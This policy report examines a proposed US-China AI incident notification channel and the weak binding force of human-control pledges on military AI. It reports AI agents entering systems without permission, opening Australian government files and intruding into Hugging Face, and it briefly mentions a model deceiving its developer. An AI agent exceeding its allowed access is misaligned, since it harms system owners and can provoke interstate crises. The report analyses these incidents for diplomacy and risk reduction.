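|---|---|---|
| June | The agent opened the files | If the ministry noticed, Beijing could ask Washington about it |
| August | OpenAI learned of the incident | Beijing would receive an early warning within two days |
| 10 September | Canberra learned of the incident | Beijing would probably have a fuller account already |

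If the ministry had noticed nothing in June, the channel would have delivered the news one to six weeks earlier. That would still have been at least a month after the intrusion, because the deadline would have started only when OpenAI learned of the incident. To shorten that delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely or check its records more often.

The case would have been different if the ministry had noticed. China's 2025 reporting rules give organisations between one and four hours to tell the authorities about a serious breach, depending on the type of organisation. Beijing might have known within a day that someone had opened government files, perhaps from computers in the United States. Without a channel, its security services would most likely have assumed that American spies were responsible. Beijing might then have retaliated in kind or publicly accused Washington,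 but it would have been very unlikely to start a war over a data portal, since governments routinely catch each other spying.

With a channel, Beijing could have asked American officials about the incident in June. Neither they nor OpenAI would have known the answer then, but if Beijing had named the portal and the time, OpenAI might have searched its records about two months before it otherwise found out. This is a strong argument for letting the victim start the conversation.

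The timing would also have been awkward, because a notice on 10 September would have reached Beijing ten days before Bessent met He in New York and two weeks before Xi visited the White House. American officials would have been tempted to delay it until Xi had gone home, but a fixed deadline would at least have made the delay a violation.

### What companies have to tell their governments

Washington could keep such a promise only if companies reported incidents to it. No comprehensive federal law requires them to, and California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer. Opening some non-public files would probably not qualify. China's rules appear to be written for organisations that suffer a breach, so they may not cover a Chinese company whose agent breaks into a system abroad.

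Each government could close its reporting gap by requiring developers to tell a national office within a day when one of their agents enters someone else's system without permission. Until both have done so, a duty officer might truthfully say "we know of no such incident" when one has occurred.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Even a prompt notice might not convince the other side. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". But he says that if AI agents reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

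The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how long the uncertainty can last. OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its report on the incident, OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For a week nobody could have given a reliable explanation, because only OpenAI could provide one and it did not yet know. Although a week is quick for an investigation, it would be a long wait for a government that thought a rival was attacking its power grid.

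A government could also disguise a failed spying operation as an accident. No notice can rule that out, but a notice is easier to believe if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion, because a spy would want to keep the intrusion secret. The victim can then check whether the activity stopped when the sender said it did, and whether the notice lists all the activity in the victim's own records.

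A country's record of reporting accidents promptly and honestly also affects how much the other side can learn from a notice or from silence. Suppose Beijing thinks that an unexplained intrusion is equally likely to be an American accident or an American attack, and that Washington promptly reports 80 per cent of its accidents and passes off 10 per cent of its attacks as accidents. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50 to 89 per cent. If none arrives, it falls to 18 per cent. If Washington reported only 20 per cent of its accidents, silence would leave the chance at 47 per cent, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from it.

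The numbers are invented, but they show why the governments should use the channel for minor incidents as well as emergencies. This fits the case that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The arithmetic also implies that once Beijing expects prompt notices, it will become more suspicious when none arrives, even if an American company has not yet noticed what its agent did. The rules should therefore provide for an interim reply that commits the government sending it to question its companies and answer by a set date.

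### What a notice gives away

A notice can expose intelligence secrets as well as a company's mistake. If it identifies the software flaw that the agent used, the victim can repair it, but American or Chinese spies may have been using the same flaw, so intelligence agencies will object to some notices. If the victim asks a detailed question, it shows how much its defenders can see. A short standard form limits what both sides reveal, because officials do not have to decide each time how much to say.

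The exchange could also be lopsided. American companies have so far been more open about such incidents than Chinese companies have. If the United States sent six notices in the first year and China sent none, members of Congress would ask why their country was confessing to its rival. American officials could not easily tell whether China had had no incidents or had hidden them. The United States could still benefit from sending notices, because their main purpose is to stop the other side from retaliating against an accident.

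### A useful small step or a silent line?

Supporters point out that a channel would neither slow either country's AI industry nor reveal much about its best models. The War on the Rocks article classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces the risk of misunderstanding. It also notes that governments can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, and that diplomats may start to treat the negotiations as an achievement in themselves.

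MacCarthy and Schonander think a full "crisis management mechanism", with agreed red lines on cyber operations and military escalation, is too ambitious for now. They prefer regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to get in touch when something urgent happens. A duty to send short notices would require little more, because the governments could agree on what to report without agreeing on red lines.

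China's record supports the sceptics. Beijing has cut military contacts to show displeasure, and it could close the AI channel during a quarrel over Taiwan, when an unexplained intrusion would be most alarming. The Russian agency Interfax, also relaying the South China Morning Post, quotes a source as saying that the two countries still have no institutional system for managing crises between their top leaders. A duty desk could not replace such a system, because if the grid failed in a large Chinese city, Xi would want to hear from Trump.

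But a notice doesn't need a reply to be useful. In 2001 the Americans needed Chinese officials to talk because they wanted their crew back. After an AI accident, a written warning could help as long as somebody in Beijing read it, even if the leadership refused to take calls. China loses little by suspending meetings, but refusing to read a warning about its own power stations would be reckless. A channel built around written notices is therefore less likely to fail than one that relies on conversations between ministers.

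An AI incident channel is probably the most useful small step available, mainly for accidents that neither side wants to turn into a confrontation. It would help much less if one side were attacking on purpose or had decided to exploit an accident politically. To test the channel before they need it, the two governments could have their duty desks rehearse the Australian case twice, once with a Chinese portal and once with an American one.

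## How far does the pledge of human control over military AI bind?

The two governments' pledges on military AI bind them very little. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a published sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 covers much more of warfare, but it does not appear in the reported Chinese account of the meeting. Neither government has defined that pledge's main terms, so an army could probably keep it while one officer approved three computer-chosen targets a minute.

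### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

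The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what comes before or after it. The United States had already gone further on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so people must take part in handling the warnings that reach the president and in carrying out his order. Under the Lima wording, a leader could order retaliation because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, and both governments would still have kept their promise because a human made the decision.

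Biden and Xi also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This commitment applies to every kind of weapon, but any government can say that it already complies.

### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope when he spoke to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported.

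Taken literally, a pledge covering "any military decisions" would apply to a drone choosing a single truck as its target, but one covering "major military actions" would not. The version about launching an operation is the weakest, because a general could satisfy it by ordering a campaign to begin, even if machines then picked every target.

In the Chinese readout, by contrast, as relayed by HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The passage does not mention weapons or armed forces. Xi had already spoken of human control in July and September, so the phrase in the Shenzhen readout does not show he agreed to anything new.

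No joint text on military AI has appeared. The White House did not respond to Frudd's questions about the agreement (*Bessent*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

The exchange Bessent described probably took place. He sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting with Xi. American diplomats at UN weapons talks in Geneva that week also said the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a report in The Guardian. But discussing human control is weaker than agreeing to it, and both accounts come from the American side.

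### Terms that nobody has defined

Bessent's word, "involved," covers a person who chooses the target of an attack, one who approves a target that a machine chose, one who watches and can switch the system off, and one who turned it on that morning. Military lawyers treat these as very different degrees of control.

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the political consequences. A drone that sank one Chinese coastguard boat near Taiwan would be a small action by the first two measures but could start a war. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a military action.

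Some defensive weapons have to react faster than a person can. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 800 metres a second arrives in about 31 seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can find, track and shoot at such a missile automatically, and Chinese warships carry similar guns. If "any military decisions" included decisions to fire these guns, both navies would already be in breach. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, addresses this problem by exempting from its special approval process certain supervised systems that protect ships and bases. The presidents' pledge would need a similar exception, but neither government has mentioned one.

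The pledge is harder to apply to AI that only gives advice, because a person still decides. During the war with Iran, a faulty AI-assisted report nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship. Humans gave the orders and caught the mistake, so the incident would not have violated any version of the pledge.

### An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds

Suppose an AI system studies drone video and phone records and recommends buildings to bomb. An officer has 20 seconds to look at each recommendation on a screen and press a button to approve or reject it. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, although the Israeli army said that its analysts had to examine targets independently.

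| Wording | Does the officer's approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Lima: human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | It does not apply to ordinary bombs. For a nuclear weapon, yes, if the person approving it had the authority to decide |
| Bessent: humans "involved" in any military decision AI makes | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous" in major military actions | Probably, because the officer can refuse |
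| Bessent: no major operation "launched" without a human | Yes, and so would an operation with no such officer, if a commander had ordered it to begin |
| Xi: AI "under human control" | Doubtful, because the officer may know too little to refuse |

If the system were wrong about one target in twenty, a list of 1,000 would contain 50 mistakes, and those 20 seconds might be the last chance to catch each one. An officer who had found the system right all morning would be tempted to stop checking.

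The speed of a campaign does not show how carefully people checked its targets. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3. One officer reviewing them all around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. A rule that guaranteed real human judgment would have to address the time and information reviewers have and how many reviewers there are, which neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen does.

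### What the two governments did at REAIM

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, produce non-binding statements. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", whose provisions included maintaining human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, yet two months later Xi accepted a similar but narrower principle in Lima. Beijing may have objected more to endorsing a document that others had drafted than to the principle.

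At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. The United States and China did not. The new US administration disliked international commitments on AI, so it had dropped the country's earlier support, and China still had not renewed its own.

### What they did in the UN weapons talks

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human action. The main UN talks on them take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

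In early September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). But before the talks ended, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards in a closed session of about 15 hours, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The removed safeguards included requirements that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike and that the weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

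The removal of the human check is important for judging Bessent's claim. The check would have applied directly to the officer with 20 seconds and required a person to look, though a quick look might have been enough. Washington helped delete it from a nonbinding draft, then two months later presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement with China. Most likely, American officials accept the general principle but do not want other countries to specify how they must apply it.

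| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, December 2024: resolution on autonomous weapons | Did not vote against | Did not vote against |
| UN General Assembly, 29 October 2026: call to negotiate rules | Voted against | Abstained |
| Geneva conference, November 2026: binding treaty | Held back | Voiced support or willingness |

In the October vote, 163 countries supported negotiations and five opposed them: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine abstained. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* adds that Washington had proposed spending five years on a non-binding document instead.

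The Geneva conference opened on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3.30 on the last morning, delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). They agreed to two more years of talks on an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who took part told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

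China appears more willing than the United States to accept binding rules, but its position commits it to little. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls that position deliberately ambiguous, since Beijing favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured", Excélsior reported. China has also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Its 2018 and 2022 papers to the Geneva talks described them as lethal systems that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a system that chose its own targets but had an off switch could fall outside the ban.

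### Did the pledge cost either side anything?

Sceptics can argue that Trump and Xi could agree on this because neither was giving anything up. Bessent came close to saying so when he told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence that anyone was yet using fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists disagree, saying drones have already struck targets on their own in some conflicts (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). But commanders in both countries want to keep control of their weapons for ordinary military reasons, so a promise to have a human somewhere in the process requires little of them.

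American conduct supports the sceptics too. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and nobody has reported any change to its plans since the Shenzhen summit. This is weak evidence, because armed forces rarely alter a programme within days of a summit. The votes and deletions of September and October are stronger evidence, because in them Washington refused more specific versions of the idea of human control.

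Even if nobody can verify a promise, it may still influence what armies write in their manuals and what they buy. The usual example is the anti-personnel landmine. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning it, and no inspector could have made it comply, yet American forces used almost none for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. That restraint weakened when a war made the mines useful, and in 2024 Washington approved sending them to Ukraine. The treaty was also a detailed written ban with more than 160 members, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one sentence in a television interview.

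Directive 3000.09 is a closer comparison. It requires weapon designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is almost as vague as Bessent's wording. But the Pentagon turned the phrase into a procedure, under which senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before developers build them and again before troops use them. A loose principle can therefore affect procurement once officials have a text to apply. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 for its own reasons, however, so it is not evidence that an agreement with China had any influence.

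Lima offers slightly better evidence that such words matter to governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) noted that China had never before said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China's delay of more than two years suggests that it saw some downside to joining them. The effect on policy is harder to find. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but its members had started work on that bill before the summit.

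So far, sceptics of the Shenzhen pledge have the better case. American weapons lawyers have no agreed text to cite, and Chinese officers have only Xi's general remark. That remark may influence the Chinese military, which takes its political direction from Xi, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new weapon had been redesigned to comply, and inspecting its software would expose other military secrets. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in June would do more to define the American side of the promise. They aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but they predate the Shenzhen pledge and neither has passed.
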